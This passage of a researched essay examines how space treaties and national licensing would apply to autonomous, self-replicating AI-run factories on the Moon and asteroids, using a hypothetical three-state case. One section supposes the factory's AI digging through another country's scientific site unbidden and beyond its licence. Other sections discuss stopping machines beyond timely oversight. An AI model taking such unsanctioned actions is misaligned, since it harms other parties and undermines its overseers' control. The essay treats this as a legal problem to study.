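# Would current space law constrain autonomous AI-directed expansion beyond Earth?

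## What would AI-directed expansion involve, and what law applies in space?

Space law consists of the treaties, customary rules, guidelines and national statutes that govern what states and companies do in space. Its foundation, the Outer Space Treaty, dates from 1967, when only governments operated in space and people on the ground directed nearly every spacecraft. Engineers have since designed machines that would mine the Moon and asteroids, manufacture goods from the material and, in some designs, copy themselves. In 2026 SpaceX told investors that it intends to put factories on the Moon, with robots doing much of the work. Whether current law would bind such machines depends partly on what they can do alone and what they need from Earth.

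### Autonomy and self-replication

A machine is autonomous to the extent that its software chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person's approval. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes the options that a NASA team weighed in 1980 for a factory on the Moon. Workers on Earth could direct each operation, with the factory's computer only managing their commands, or the computer could handle routine tasks while people supervised. The team also considered letting people live in the factory and help it grow. AI-directed expansion is the spread of mining, manufacturing and spacecraft beyond Earth in which software, not people, makes most operating decisions, which puts it towards the autonomous end of this range.

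Self-replication is a separate property, the ability of a machine, or a factory of cooperating machines, to build working copies of itself from local materials. The theory comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. A von Neumann probe is a self-replicating spacecraft that travels to a new place, copies itself there and sends the copies on. Engineers measure a design's progress by its closure, the share of its own components that it can reproduce. A factory with 90 percent closure needs someone to supply the other 10 percent.

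Combining the two properties gives three cases. An AI-operated probe may navigate, choose targets and dig without human help, but it doesn't copy itself, so there are only as many probes as people have launched. An Earth-supplied factory makes most of each copy from local material but needs some parts sent by rocket, typically chips, sensors and other precision parts. Whoever controls those shipments can stop its growth. A self-sufficient factory needs nothing from Earth, and its growth ends only when it runs short of material or energy, its own software halts it, or somebody intervenes on site or by radio. For a legal system that works through launch sites, companies and officials on Earth, the move from an Earth-supplied factory to a self-sufficient one matters more than any improvement in the software's abilities.

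### The arithmetic of growth

The doubling time of a self-replicating system is the time it takes to double its number or mass. If a factory starts with mass M₀ and has a doubling time T, its mass after t years is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

A 100-tonne factory that doubles every year reaches about 102,000 tonnes in ten years and about 105 million in twenty. The table also shows how much Earth would have to send if the factory had 96 percent closure. Peter Marinko's *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) gives 96 percent as the top of the range assumed in the 1980 NASA study.

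| Years | Total mass (tonnes) | Parts sent from Earth so far, at 96% closure (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 124 |
| 10 | 102,400 | about 4,100 |
| 15 | about 3.3 million | about 131,000 |
| 20 | about 105 million | about 4.2 million |

A factory that can copy itself could finish a large job much sooner than one that cannot. An earlier working group imagined a 100-ton plant on the Moon that would make a million tons of solar cells, enough for 500 gigawatts of generating capacity. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that a plant making only solar cells would take 6,000 years, at roughly 167 tons a year. If the plant and its copies each made one new plant a year for the first ten years, the resulting 1,024 plants would finish the job in about six more.

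These figures depend heavily on the doubling time, which nobody has measured for a real system. An engineering study, *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), estimates that a benchmark set of production equipment would make 24.5 tonnes a year under nominal published assumptions, but only 2.24 tonnes with a slower printer, less usable sunlight and a fifth of the output rejected. If a factory designed to double every year had the same roughly elevenfold shortfall, it would take about eleven years to double. After twenty years, the original 100 tonnes would have grown to about 350 tonnes instead of 105 million. A tenfold error in estimated productivity could therefore be the difference between a modest industrial site and one that regulators would struggle to keep track of at all.

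### Designs from 1980 to 2020

Official engineering work on a self-copying lunar factory began with a 1980 summer study, which NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education held at the University of Santa Clara and NASA published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Its chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposes an automated, reprogrammable and remotely controlled factory that would make many products as well as copies of itself, each able to replicate further. The team started from a seed of 100 tons because it judged that NASA could credibly land that much. According to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024), which also surveys later work, the finished factory would produce a duplicate in a year. The space scientist Philip Metzger and his team proposed a more gradual start, in which the first robots would make machines at roughly the level of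 the 1700s and further deliveries from Earth would improve them step by step. Justin Lewis-Weber's 2016 concept begins with one light seed factory that would copy itself, make components for solar power stations and build an electromagnetic launcher to send them to orbit.

None of these designs went beyond paper studies. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) therefore considered what engineers could build with current or nearly current technology. They proposed a much smaller design, a probe of under 100 kilograms that would use material from asteroids. A robotic arm would collect metal powder, a printer would shape it into parts, and the same arm would assemble them. By their estimate, the probe could reproduce about 70 percent of its mass (47 of 70 kilograms). It would be a small Earth-supplied factory, carrying the rest from the start as a stock of spares, including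 computers, radios, sensors, solar cells and optics. Replication would stop when the stock ran out.

Borgue and Hein gave two main reasons for stopping at 70 percent. Machines that print solar cells and electronics were large, heavy and hard to copy. And the AI of the time could not run a large, self-directed mining and manufacturing operation, so they kept the system small enough for people on Earth to manage. The second reason has weakened much more than the first, because software has improved enormously since 2020, while making a chip from asteroid rock depends on chemistry and precision machinery.

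### SpaceX's lunar plans

SpaceX has now taken up the idea, setting out its plan in the filing that preceded its stock-market listing in June 2026. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company intends to make satellites for AI computing in space from raw materials it extracts on the Moon, using chips shipped from Earth. A "lunar mass driver", a long electromagnetic launcher, would throw the finished satellites into space without rockets. On an earnings call on 4 August, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that robots would help build the factories and predicted that "it's going to happen". Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, quotes Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, who thinks lunar manufacturing is reasonable because launching from the Moon's weaker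 gravity takes less fuel. Kovac also notes that Musk's timelines often slip.

Musk went further in a post on X later that month, as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says 1 Million Optimus Robots, 1 GW of Solar Could...* (2026) reports. He wrote that about a million of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots, together with about a gigawatt of solar power, would make up "the first Von Neumann Probe", able to copy itself entirely from local materials on any sufficiently large planet or moon.

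The filing describes an Earth-supplied factory that makes satellites, and its plan does not depend on the factory copying itself. Musk's post describes a self-sufficient factory. The difference is largely the chips, and the table above gives a sense of its size. Even at 96 percent closure, a factory doubling every year would need about 2.1 million tonnes of parts from Earth in the twentieth year. Musk has said he hopes Starship, SpaceX's giant rocket, will carry more than a million tons to orbit and perhaps ten million a year eventually, but landing cargo on the Moon takes much more fuel than reaching orbit.

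So far SpaceX has demonstrated the transport better than the factory. By early August 2026 it was preparing Starship for its fourteenth test flight, having released 20 communications satellites on the thirteenth. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, notes that Musk gave no details about the factory's robots. In November NASA chose eight companies, SpaceX among them, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts to carry equipment to the Moon. According to Osmonbekov, NASA plans to have power, cargo and communications systems there between 2029 and 2032, and a base fit for astronauts after that. A lunar factory would need much the same power and communications. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a published roadmap that would increase space-based computing about a thousandfold, from about one gigawatt a year at the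 end of 2027 to about a terawatt a year within several years. The paper treats this roadmap as a sign that firms are seriously pursuing the building blocks of autonomous space industry.

### How close is a self-sufficient factory?

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues that self-replicating probes are close. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), he reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors, potentially from materials available in any star system, and has identified a way to print neural-network circuitry from similar materials. A robot that can print both can make the moving and controlling parts of another robot. Ellery also argues that newer technology shrinks the old designs. An early probe concept had a 450-tonne factory with separate mining, processing, fabrication, assembly, storage and repair units, and 3D printing alone would merge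 parts of fabrication and assembly. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) develops the same lunar scheme, with an industry that recycles all its chemical reagents and draws nuclear power from lunar resources. The scheme also needs material from asteroids to close the cycle completely.

Marinko, a career metallurgist and process engineer, thinks such accounts treat the hard part too briefly. Turning ore into metal on Earth relies on gravity, water and air, and nobody has demonstrated the alternatives for asteroid dust at industrial scale. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, and making those linings requires a furnace. The last few percent of closure, which designers often leave to shipments from Earth, includes the items that are hardest to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors, and even wire insulation, which on Earth comes almost entirely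 from the petrochemical industry. A probe on an interstellar voyage of tens of thousands of years would also have to survive radiation damage and slow decay in its materials, and the longest any spacecraft has kept working is about 50 years. He does not think physics forbids replication, but he asks for a complete process flowsheet, from raw rock to finished part, for even one simple metal, and says he knows of none.

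Some of these objections weigh less in the solar system than between the stars. A factory that can reach its first site in days does not have to survive millennia of ageing, and the Moon has some gravity. Carbon is also available, since Borgue and Hein list carbon-rich asteroids as the most common type, although turning it into plastics would take an industry of its own. The objection about chips and precision parts still applies. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* is fairly optimistic about making a limited range of products off Earth over the next few decades, but it similarly concludes that an unattended industrial network must also renew its own precision hardware and measuring instruments. Ellery's printed motors are progress on one component, but they do not amount to a closed production cycle, and "imminent" is too strong for what he has shown. An Earth-supplied factory looks decades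 away or less, while the date of a self-sufficient one is highly uncertain and could move closer quickly if AI speeds up the engineering.

### The factory case

A specific example makes the legal questions easier to test. In the hypothetical factory case, a company in State A launches a robotic factory from State B. AI made in State C runs the factory, which copies itself on the Moon and sends copies to asteroids.

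One country could fill all three roles. SpaceX is an American company with American launch sites, and it bought the AI developer xAI in 2026. But space ventures often cross borders. NASA's 2020 contracts for lunar soil went to both the Japanese company ispace and its subsidiary in Luxembourg. Keeping the three states apart shows whether a rule depends on the company's nationality, the place of launch or the origin of the software. The factory starts out Earth-supplied, with chips launched from State B, and may later become self-sufficient. Its first unit left Earth on a rocket, but the copies did not, and those on asteroids came from machines built on the Moon.

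### The layers of space law

Five United Nations treaties form the core of space law. The party counts below are as of 1 January 2025 and come from *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), the official list from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA).

| Treaty | Main subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | General principles for exploring and using space | 116 |
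| Rescue Agreement (1968) | Help for astronauts; return of astronauts and space objects | 100 |
| Liability Convention (1972) | Compensation for damage | 100 |
| Registration Convention (1975) | Registers of objects launched into space | 76 |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | The Moon and other bodies, including their resources | 17 |

Fewer states have joined the space treaties with more specific rules. In *Governing Outer Space*, a Harvard study of how to repair the system, Sandler (2025) observes that no spacefaring power has ratified the Moon Agreement, the treaty that deals most directly with mining. Some states have not joined even the Outer Space Treaty. Secure World Foundation (2025), a policy organisation, counted 18 such states among the members of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, where governments negotiate space law. If State B were one of them, the Outer Space Treaty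 would not bind it as a treaty, even though the factory launches from its territory.

General international law fills part of that gap. It applies in space as it does on Earth, and Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires parties to respect it. It includes the rules of state responsibility, under which a state must answer for breaches of international law that count as its own acts. It also includes custom. A customary rule exists when states generally and consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Such a rule can bind a state that never signed the relevant treaty, but showing that the rule exists is difficult. Sandler takes the mining of space resources as the most advanced example. The United States and Luxembourg have passed laws in its favour, and NASA has bought lunar soil under contract, but many states still deny that any of this has made new law.

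Under a separate treaty system, the International Telecommunication Union, which had 194 parties on the UN list, coordinates radio frequencies and some orbits. The machines in the factory case would need frequencies for as long as they communicate with Earth. The union has no authority over mining or manufacture.

Soft law consists of guidelines and declarations that do not legally bind states. It includes the UN committee's 2019 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities and the Artemis Accords, US-led principles for lunar exploration that 59 states had signed by December 2025. Officials at several space agencies told Sandler that they weigh the costs and benefits of following the sustainability guidelines. Soft law is therefore weakest where a state or company has the most to gain from ignoring it, as one might with a factory that doubles every year.

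National law is the part of space law that applies directly to companies. Governments use it to license launches and satellites, and a few also use it to grant companies rights in the resources they extract. It changes faster than the treaties. In April 2026, at the 65th session of the UN committee's Legal Subcommittee, Norway reported that its parliament had passed a new space act in December 2025 to replace one from 1969. Its civil aviation authority would become the regulator, and the act would take effect on 1 July 2026, although the detailed regulations were not yet ready.

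The treaties affect a company through that national layer. A treaty binds the states that have consented to it, usually by ratification. A company cannot ratify a treaty and ordinarily cannot breach one. The Outer Space Treaty's prohibitions therefore bind States A, B and C. They affect the company in State A once that state has turned them into a statute, licence condition or order that its officials and courts can enforce against the company's managers, bank accounts and equipment on the ground. Article VI of the treaty obliges states to supervise their private operators, and Chile told the same UN session that oversight of non-governmental actors lies exclusively with the state. If State A has ratified the treaty but passed no law to carry it out, other states can complain to State A, but the company may have broken no rule that a local court would apply. The AI from State C is even further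 removed from the treaties. It has signed nothing and holds no licence, so a legal order can change what the factory does only if someone who is subject to the law and can still reach the software changes its instructions.

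## Which state answers for an AI-run mission?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes some government responsible for a company's machines in space, but lawyers still disagree about what several of its words mean. This mattered little while each mission belonged to one government. It matters more when a company from one country launches from another, and AI can involve a third country, where the software's developer works.

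### The text of Article VI

The official text, in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, has three sentences. The first makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out, and for "assuring" that those activities conform to the treaty. The second requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty" for the activities of non-governmental entities, which include companies. Authorization usually takes the form of a licence, and supervision must continue after the regulator issues it. The third covers international organisations. If one ran a lunar factory, the organisation and any of its members that have joined the treaty would both be responsible for compliance.

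The first two sentences began as a Soviet draft. Jack Wright Nelson, a law professor, tells the history in Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025). The Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space, while the United States, home to AT&T, whose Telstar satellite had launched in 1962, wanted to let them in. The compromise let companies operate but required a state to answer for them. American negotiators accepted the Soviet wording after replacing "bodies corporate" with "entities". Two Soviet jurists, Zhukov and Kolosov, later wrote that letting companies into space was each country's internal affair, but that international responsibility for what they did there "rests entirely with the state".

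### The ordinary rule on private conduct

Under general international law, a state is not usually responsible for what private people do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under those rules, responsibility depends on attribution, the test of whether the law treats conduct as the state's own act.

Private conduct passes this test only in special circumstances, which Robison sets out in *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment* (University of Bologna Law Review, 2020). A company may be exercising governmental authority under national law, or acting on a government's instructions or under its direction or control. A state may also adopt private conduct afterwards, as Iran did when its government endorsed and prolonged the student-led seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. Government funding alone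 is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice refused to attribute all of the Nicaraguan contras' acts to the United States, despite heavy American subsidies, because the evidence did not show that Washington controlled them closely enough.

A company that acts purely for itself falls outside these categories. Its home state may still break the law if it had a duty to prevent the harm and did not try, but then the complaining state has to show what officials should have done. Where the law attributes the company's conduct to the state, the state cannot defend itself by showing that its officials were careful. The Commission's articles allow treaties to set a different rule, and most space lawyers think Article VI does so.

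### What is a national activity?

*Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) traces the majority reading of Article VI to the jurist Bin Cheng, who called the article "almost revolutionary". In Cheng's view, a company's space activity is a national activity of the state that has legal authority over the company, unless another state has a stronger claim. Any breach of the treaty by the company counts as a breach by the state.

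Cheng's main argument rests on the word "and" in Article VI. Treaties commonly oblige states to ensure that private parties comply, which lawyers usually treat as a duty to take reasonable care. Article VI contains such a clause, but "and" joins it to an earlier clause that makes states responsible for the activities themselves, so the earlier clause must add something. Cheng also argued that if national activities were only those that a state already answers for under the general rule, Article VI would merely repeat that rule. The bargain between the United States and the Soviet Union fits Cheng's broader reading, as does much later practice. The Moon Agreement restates Article VI's rule and refers expressly to non-governmental entities under a state's jurisdiction. Few states have joined that agreement, but the UN General Assembly adopted its text without a vote. New Zealand requires licences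 even for some launches overseas.

Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, made the most thorough attack on this view in a 2010 book. He complained that Cheng and his followers rarely explained their method of interpretation, and he applied the rules for interpreting treaties in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties step by step. He concluded that "national activities" means "activities of the nation", so a private mission counts only if the general rules attribute it to the state. Nelson notes that Article II may support him, because lawyers often read "national appropriation" there as a ban on states acquiring territory. Steven Bartz later pointed out that "national" is missing from the sentence on authorization and supervision. If the omission is deliberate, states must license and supervise purely private missions but do not answer for the missions themselves.

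Robison reaches a similar position, mainly on grounds of fairness. Sea Launch, which launched rockets from a platform at sea, had American, Russian, Norwegian and Ukrainian partners and was incorporated in the Cayman Islands. The majority reading could make all of their governments responsible, and perhaps Britain too, regardless of how much each partner did. Planetary Resources, an American company that planned to mine asteroids, took a large investment from the government of Luxembourg. On the majority reading, the United States had to license the company, monitor it and answer for its mistakes, while Luxembourg stood to share the benefits. Robison would instead ask how much control each government had over the company, looking at its ownership, structure and contracts. Under that test, the United States would still be responsible for a company working for NASA, but there might be no state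 responsible for a company mining the Moon on its own account.

Robison admits, however, that the majority reading "is not invalid", and he proposes that states gradually change their own laws until practice supports something narrower. His article is therefore largely a proposal for what the law should become. The narrow reading also means that purely private missions might not have to conform to the treaty at all, because, as Nelson explains, the duty to assure conformity covers only national activities. He cites a Canadian government brief that attributes more than 70 percent of space activities to non-state actors. Stotler thinks that careful lawyers can reach either result by the accepted rules of interpretation. But state practice supports the majority reading, which is the safer guide to how governments would argue today.

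The choice also affects who makes new law, because a company's conduct can contribute to customary law if it counts as its state's conduct. Nelson takes this point from the legal scholar M. J. Durkee, who argues that a state implicitly accepts a legal rule if it stays silent while its company asserts that rule in space. In the factory case, the company might announce that other operators must keep out of a crater where its machines are digging. If State A said nothing, other governments could reasonably treat the announcement as State A's position.

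### Which state is the appropriate one?

Even the majority reading needs a test for matching an activity to a state. One candidate is registration, since launching States must enter their space objects in a national register. Robison objects that several launching States can agree among themselves which of them registers an object, so an operator could look for the least demanding state. Another candidate is nationality, which British law uses, but that test alone would miss a foreign company operating from a state's territory.

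Cheng preferred jurisdiction, a state's legal power to make and enforce rules. He ranked power over territory first, power over ships and spacecraft second, and power over nationals abroad third. Robison illustrates the ranking with a passenger who commits an offence on a foreign ship. The port state can arrest the passenger in port, and the state whose flag the ship flies can do so on the high seas. No state has territory on the Moon, so the main candidates for a lunar factory are the state that registered it and the state where the company is incorporated.

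The second sentence of Article VI also does not identify the "appropriate" State that must authorize and supervise. The singular suggests only one. The UN declaration of 1963 that preceded the treaty used "the State concerned", which is no clearer. Robison thinks that insisting on a single state would be a mistake, since it would encourage operators to shop for a lenient regulator and would excuse the other governments involved. According to *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), an International Institute of Space Law working group report on AI, most writers think that the appropriate State is at least the one with jurisdiction over the space object. This leaves open whether other States share the duty, and if they do, two regulators may each assume that the other is supervising.

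### Everything a company does, or only treaty breaches?

Lawyers also debate whether states accept full responsibility for their companies' activities in space or need only ensure that those activities comply with the Outer Space Treaty. Most writers favour full responsibility, and the working group's report extends it to AI used within a national activity.

Full responsibility arises only when conduct breaches an international obligation, so if the factory's owner fails to pay a supplier, State A has not broken international law. The two views differ over obligations that come from outside the treaty, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. On the broad view, a company's conduct contrary to such a rule would be its state's breach. On the limited view, the state would only have to ensure that its companies followed the treaty. The difference may be small in practice, because Article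 III brings general international law, including the Charter, into the treaty. Conduct in space that violates the Charter will therefore often violate the treaty as well.

### A satellite in four countries

AI makes it harder to decide which state is responsible for a mission, because the software can depend on people and equipment in many places. A December 2024 report by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, an association of space lawyers, describes a hypothetical communications satellite that relies on AI and cloud computing. One state operates the satellite, a company in a second country developed and maintains the AI, the cloud server is in a third, and the data centre is in a fourth.

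The group could not agree on which state should authorize and supervise this satellite. One member argued that the software developer's state could be responsible if writing software for space counts as a national activity in outer space. In that member's view, this state is probably the only one able to supervise the software's maintenance and updates. Others thought the state that deploys, controls and operates the satellite should be responsible, not one that only provides the servers.

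Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, argue that the developer's state should be included because the wording of Article VI is open enough to cover it and it is generally in the best position to control how the software is built. Stefan-Michael Wedenig, who was also a member of the working group, gives the reasoning in more detail in his own commentary, McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*. He argues that an activity on Earth can count as a space activity if its main purpose lies in space, which would cover software written specially for spacecraft. The activity is "national" because the state has jurisdiction over the developer on its territory. And since a foreign regulator cannot effectively supervise that developer, only the home state can carry out the duties in Article VI. He acknowledges in a note that a team spread over several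 countries could produce several responsible states.

The working group's own report contains a good reply. A developer of navigation software works on Earth, and its product goes into a spacecraft much as a solar panel, camera or propulsion system does. Nobody thinks that the state where a firm makes cameras must supervise every mission that carries one.

Wedenig's argument is also limited to narrow AI, which handles one kind of problem, and to software intended for space. These limits matter more now than when he made the argument. A factory that has to mine, build, repair and plan might well run on a general-purpose model that its developer sells for thousands of uses on Earth. Developing such a model is hard to describe as an activity directed mainly at space.

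The argument from supervision depends on whether the developer can still change the software. If the developer in State C runs the model on its own servers and sends commands or updates to the Moon, State C can order it to make changes, and it is reasonable to treat that work as a space activity. If the company in State A has bought a copy that runs on the factory's own computers, the developer may be unable to change anything, and State C could supervise the developer closely without affecting the factory. The better general answer is therefore the operating state, along with the developer's state where the developer still runs or updates the software.

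### Decisions that nobody foresaw

Suppose the factory's AI decides to dig through a site where another country has placed scientific instruments. Nobody told it to, and nobody at the company expected it. Under the general rules, the state might not be responsible, because private conduct counts as the state's own mainly when the state instructs, directs or controls it, and here the government did none of these.

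On the majority reading of Article VI, attribution is the same whether a human or an AI made the decision. Responsibility attaches to the activity, here the company's mining operation, including what its machines do during it. An AI is neither a government agency nor a non-governmental entity, so its decisions are part of the operation of whoever runs it. The company could not avoid this by arguing that the digging went beyond its licence. Cheng's test is whether the state has legal authority over the activity, which it has whether or not the company follows the licence.

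Massingham and Stephens, in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*, accept that this is what Article VI literally means. They expect autonomous systems in space to malfunction occasionally, and under the text a state would answer even if it did not know of the activity and no person had intended it. They think such broad responsibility makes sense as a way to encourage care, but they call the result perverse in war. International law normally treats a private group's violence as a state's own use of force only if the state had "effective control" over the group. Article VI appears to set a much lower threshold, so a programming error could in theory draw a country into an armed conflict. One way to avoid this is to classify the event as a mistake. According to a leading commentary on the Geneva Conventions, mistakes do not trigger the law of armed conflict, even if the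 state remains internationally responsible. Massingham and Stephens wonder how far a state that never required failsafes could rely on that excuse. They also found no state practice on attributing an autonomous act in space.

Once conduct is attributed to a state, the AI's unpredictability can still affect whether that conduct breached an obligation. International law has no general requirement that a state intended the harm, so the answer depends on the particular rule. Some prohibitions depend only on the result. The duty of due regard for other states' interests depends more on how carefully the state and its operator behaved, and State A could argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the digging. An AI's surprising choice may therefore show that there was no breach, but the choice is still attributed to the state. Compensation for damage in space depends on fault, so an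 operator could argue that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI in orbit* describes this defence.

Nelson thinks the majority and narrow readings would usually lead to the same outcome. A state cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and if it overlooks a violation, other states can accuse it of failing to supervise. This reasoning covers officials who were careless or approved the wrong thing, but not a case in which State A licensed a sensible mission and supervised it properly, and the AI broke a treaty rule before anyone could react. State A would answer for that breach on the majority reading, but on the narrow reading it did its duty and no state answers. Autonomous machines make such cases much more likely, so the old dispute over "national activities" may matter more for them than it did for satellites.

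### Supervising a machine that is unpredictable or far away

Space law specialists Martin and Freeland write that private activities need authorization and continuing supervision even when AI agents carry them out, and that people will have to intervene after the initial programming. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't specify how states should supervise. Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar explain in *Responsibility in Space Law* that in practice states do so through licences, often with technical, financial or administrative conditions. National systems differ in how well they do this, and the United States has long lacked an agency with clear authority over some activities after launch.

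The treaty's wording suggests that supervision is looser than command. Article VIII gives the state of registry "jurisdiction and control" over a space object, while Article VI requires only supervision. Commenting on Nelson's post, the legal scholar Márquez Carrasco suggested treating supervision as a duty of due diligence, under which states take reasonable and proportionate measures and require companies to run risk assessments, compliance systems and transparent reporting. On this view, a regulator need not approve each decision by the factory's AI. But if the operator cannot predict what the AI will do, the regulator cannot rely on the operator's forecasts. Reasonable supervision would then have to include limits that hold whatever the AI decides, such as a maximum number of copies, as well as logs that officials can inspect and a tested way to stop the machines.

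Distance can make an AI-run mission harder to stop. The working group's report, discussing human control of military systems, calls real-time intervention impractical because of communication delays, and Wedenig and Nelson list freedom from those delays among the attractions of AI. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the supervised process moves. A radio signal takes a little over a second to reach the Moon and between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. Nobody on Earth could intervene in time during an AI-controlled landing on Mars. But a factory on Mars that doubles every year would grow by less than a hundredth of one percent during the longest exchange of signals. Officials could supervise its expansion well, provided that the operator reported honestly and the AI followed instructions.

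States could not supervise a von Neumann probe at another star in the ordinary sense, because they could read its reports but not act on them in time. The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a reply would reach the probe roughly eight and a half years after the probe sent the report. By then, a system that doubled in size every year would be about 360 times as large.

Article VI could apply to such a mission in two ways. If supervision means only reasonable effort, the state must do whatever is possible, which after departure is very little. If the treaty's requirement of continuing supervision for private activity in space is strict, a company that launches a machine beyond any useful oversight cannot meet it. The second reading fits the text better, and it would mean that the state breaches Article VI when it grants the licence, years before the probe does any harm.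 No government has yet had to choose between the two readings. Built-in limits might offer a middle course. For example, a probe could be designed to stop copying itself unless it receives fresh permission, which a regulator could withhold without having to react quickly. Before relying on such a limit, a state would need convincing engineering evidence that it would survive many generations of copying.

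### Who answers in the factory case?

State A is the clearest candidate. The company belongs to its legal system, so on the majority reading the mining and building are State A's national activities, and State A is also the most natural "appropriate State" to license and supervise them. This does not depend on where the rocket took off. Under Article VI, it also does not depend on whether people launched a particular machine from Earth, because responsibility follows the activity. State A answers for what the copies do on the Moon and the asteroids while the company runs them.

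| State | Link to the factory | Majority reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home of the company | Answers for the company's breaches; must authorize and supervise | Must authorize and supervise; answers for the company's breaches only if it directs or controls the company or adopts its acts |
| B | Launch site | Answers for the launch; answers for later operations only if it keeps authority over the factory, for instance as state of registry | Must authorize and supervise a private launch |
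| C | Home of the AI developer | Probably does not answer, unless the developer still runs or updates the software | Answers only if its government directs or controls the developer or adopts its acts |

State B's main legal risk comes from being a launching State, which may have to pay compensation long after launch. If State B also registered the factory, it would have jurisdiction and control over it, and it would be hard to argue that State B was not an appropriate State. State A and State B would then do well to agree in writing before launch which of them supervises what. The agreement could divide supervision between them, but it would not remove other countries' claims against either one.

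If State A has not joined the Outer Space Treaty, governments with a complaint would have to prove that the same rule is part of customary international law, or turn to State B and State C. A company that wanted to avoid supervision would therefore have a reason to incorporate in a country outside the treaty, although State B could still refuse it a launch.

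## What does the Outer Space Treaty forbid an expanding system to do?

State A has to answer for the factory only if the factory breaches a rule. In the official text from the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, Article I of the Outer Space Treaty lets every state explore and use space and celestial bodies on an equal basis, within the limits of international law. A state needs no consent from other states or any international body before it or its companies land and start work. The factory may therefore dig, build and copy itself unless another rule forbids it. No article mentions self-replication, the number of machines a state may have or how fast they may spread.

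Article I also sets two limits. The first, that exploration and use must benefit all countries, is too general to constrain much. It sets no share of profits, and a 1996 UN General Assembly declaration on the subject leaves states free to decide how they cooperate. The second, free access to all areas of celestial bodies, is more concrete. It cannot mean that anyone may pass through a working plant at will, since Article XII requires visitors to other states' installations to give notice and avoid disturbing normal operations. The drafters evidently expected states to have stations, which must occupy some ground, but excluding others from a whole crater would be much harder to justify.

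### Is mining a form of appropriation?

Article II bars "national appropriation" of space and celestial bodies. A state may not acquire them by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying them, or "by any other means". The ban clearly covers open claims of sovereignty, though states still make them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* records a 2024 declaration by Colombia that its segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, is part of Colombia. State A could not lawfully claim a lunar crater in this way.

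The company might argue that Article II restrains only nations. That argument fails on the majority reading of Article VI, under which the company's conduct counts as State A's. The company would still struggle to gain title to land on the narrow reading, because title needs a government to recognise and enforce it, and State A could hardly do so without treating the land as its own to give.

The treaty's effect on mining is less clear, because Article II prohibits national appropriation of celestial bodies but does not mention material extracted from them. Signatories of NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) affirm that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves room for some extraction to count as appropriation, but the Accords contain no test for when it does. The Accords also require extraction to comply with the treaty, and signatories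 commit to informing the UN Secretary-General about it. Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026) reports that Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026. There were 59 at the end of 2025.

The Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, considers Article II unambiguous. In its view, extracting resources implies owning or licensing them, and the treaty rules out appropriation by means of use, so it also doubts the national laws that give companies rights in what they mine. Supporters of mining often compare it to fishing on the high seas, where no state owns the water but a crew owns its catch. The comparison is imperfect because fish breed, while a used-up deposit of lunar ice is gone.

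Both sides can cite the Moon Agreement of 1979. It repeats the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation almost word for word, then adds that natural resources "in place" cannot become anyone's property. If the original ban already covered resources, the addition would be unnecessary, and "in place" suggests that somebody may own them after digging them out. Critics can answer that drafters often spell out what an earlier text implied, and that a treaty with 17 parties is weak evidence of what the 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty agreed.

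"Unambiguous" is too strong, because modest extraction is very probably lawful. If consuming any local material were appropriation, the factory would breach the treaty by melting its first load of soil, and so would an astronaut by drinking water from polar ice. Even the Moon Agreement lets its parties take samples and use minerals in quantities appropriate to support their missions. The dispute is about extraction on an industrial scale, which is the factory's purpose.

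No court has settled this question. The treaty has no dispute-settlement mechanism, according to the Stimson Center. The International Court of Justice can decide a case between states only if both accept its jurisdiction, and the United States, China and Russia have not given general consent. A test case would also need actual mining to rule on, and nobody has yet mined space material on a commercial scale. A UN working group is discussing principles for resource use, but it cannot issue a binding ruling.

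The growing number of Accords signatories does not settle the question either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice helps determine a treaty's meaning when it shows that the parties agree on that meaning. The 78 signatories are at most about two-thirds of the Outer Space Treaty's parties, and China and Russia have declined to join. The Stimson Center says NASA had little choice about excluding China, because a 2011 American law, the Wolf Amendment, bans cooperation with bodies tied to the Chinese government.

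### When does use become occupation?

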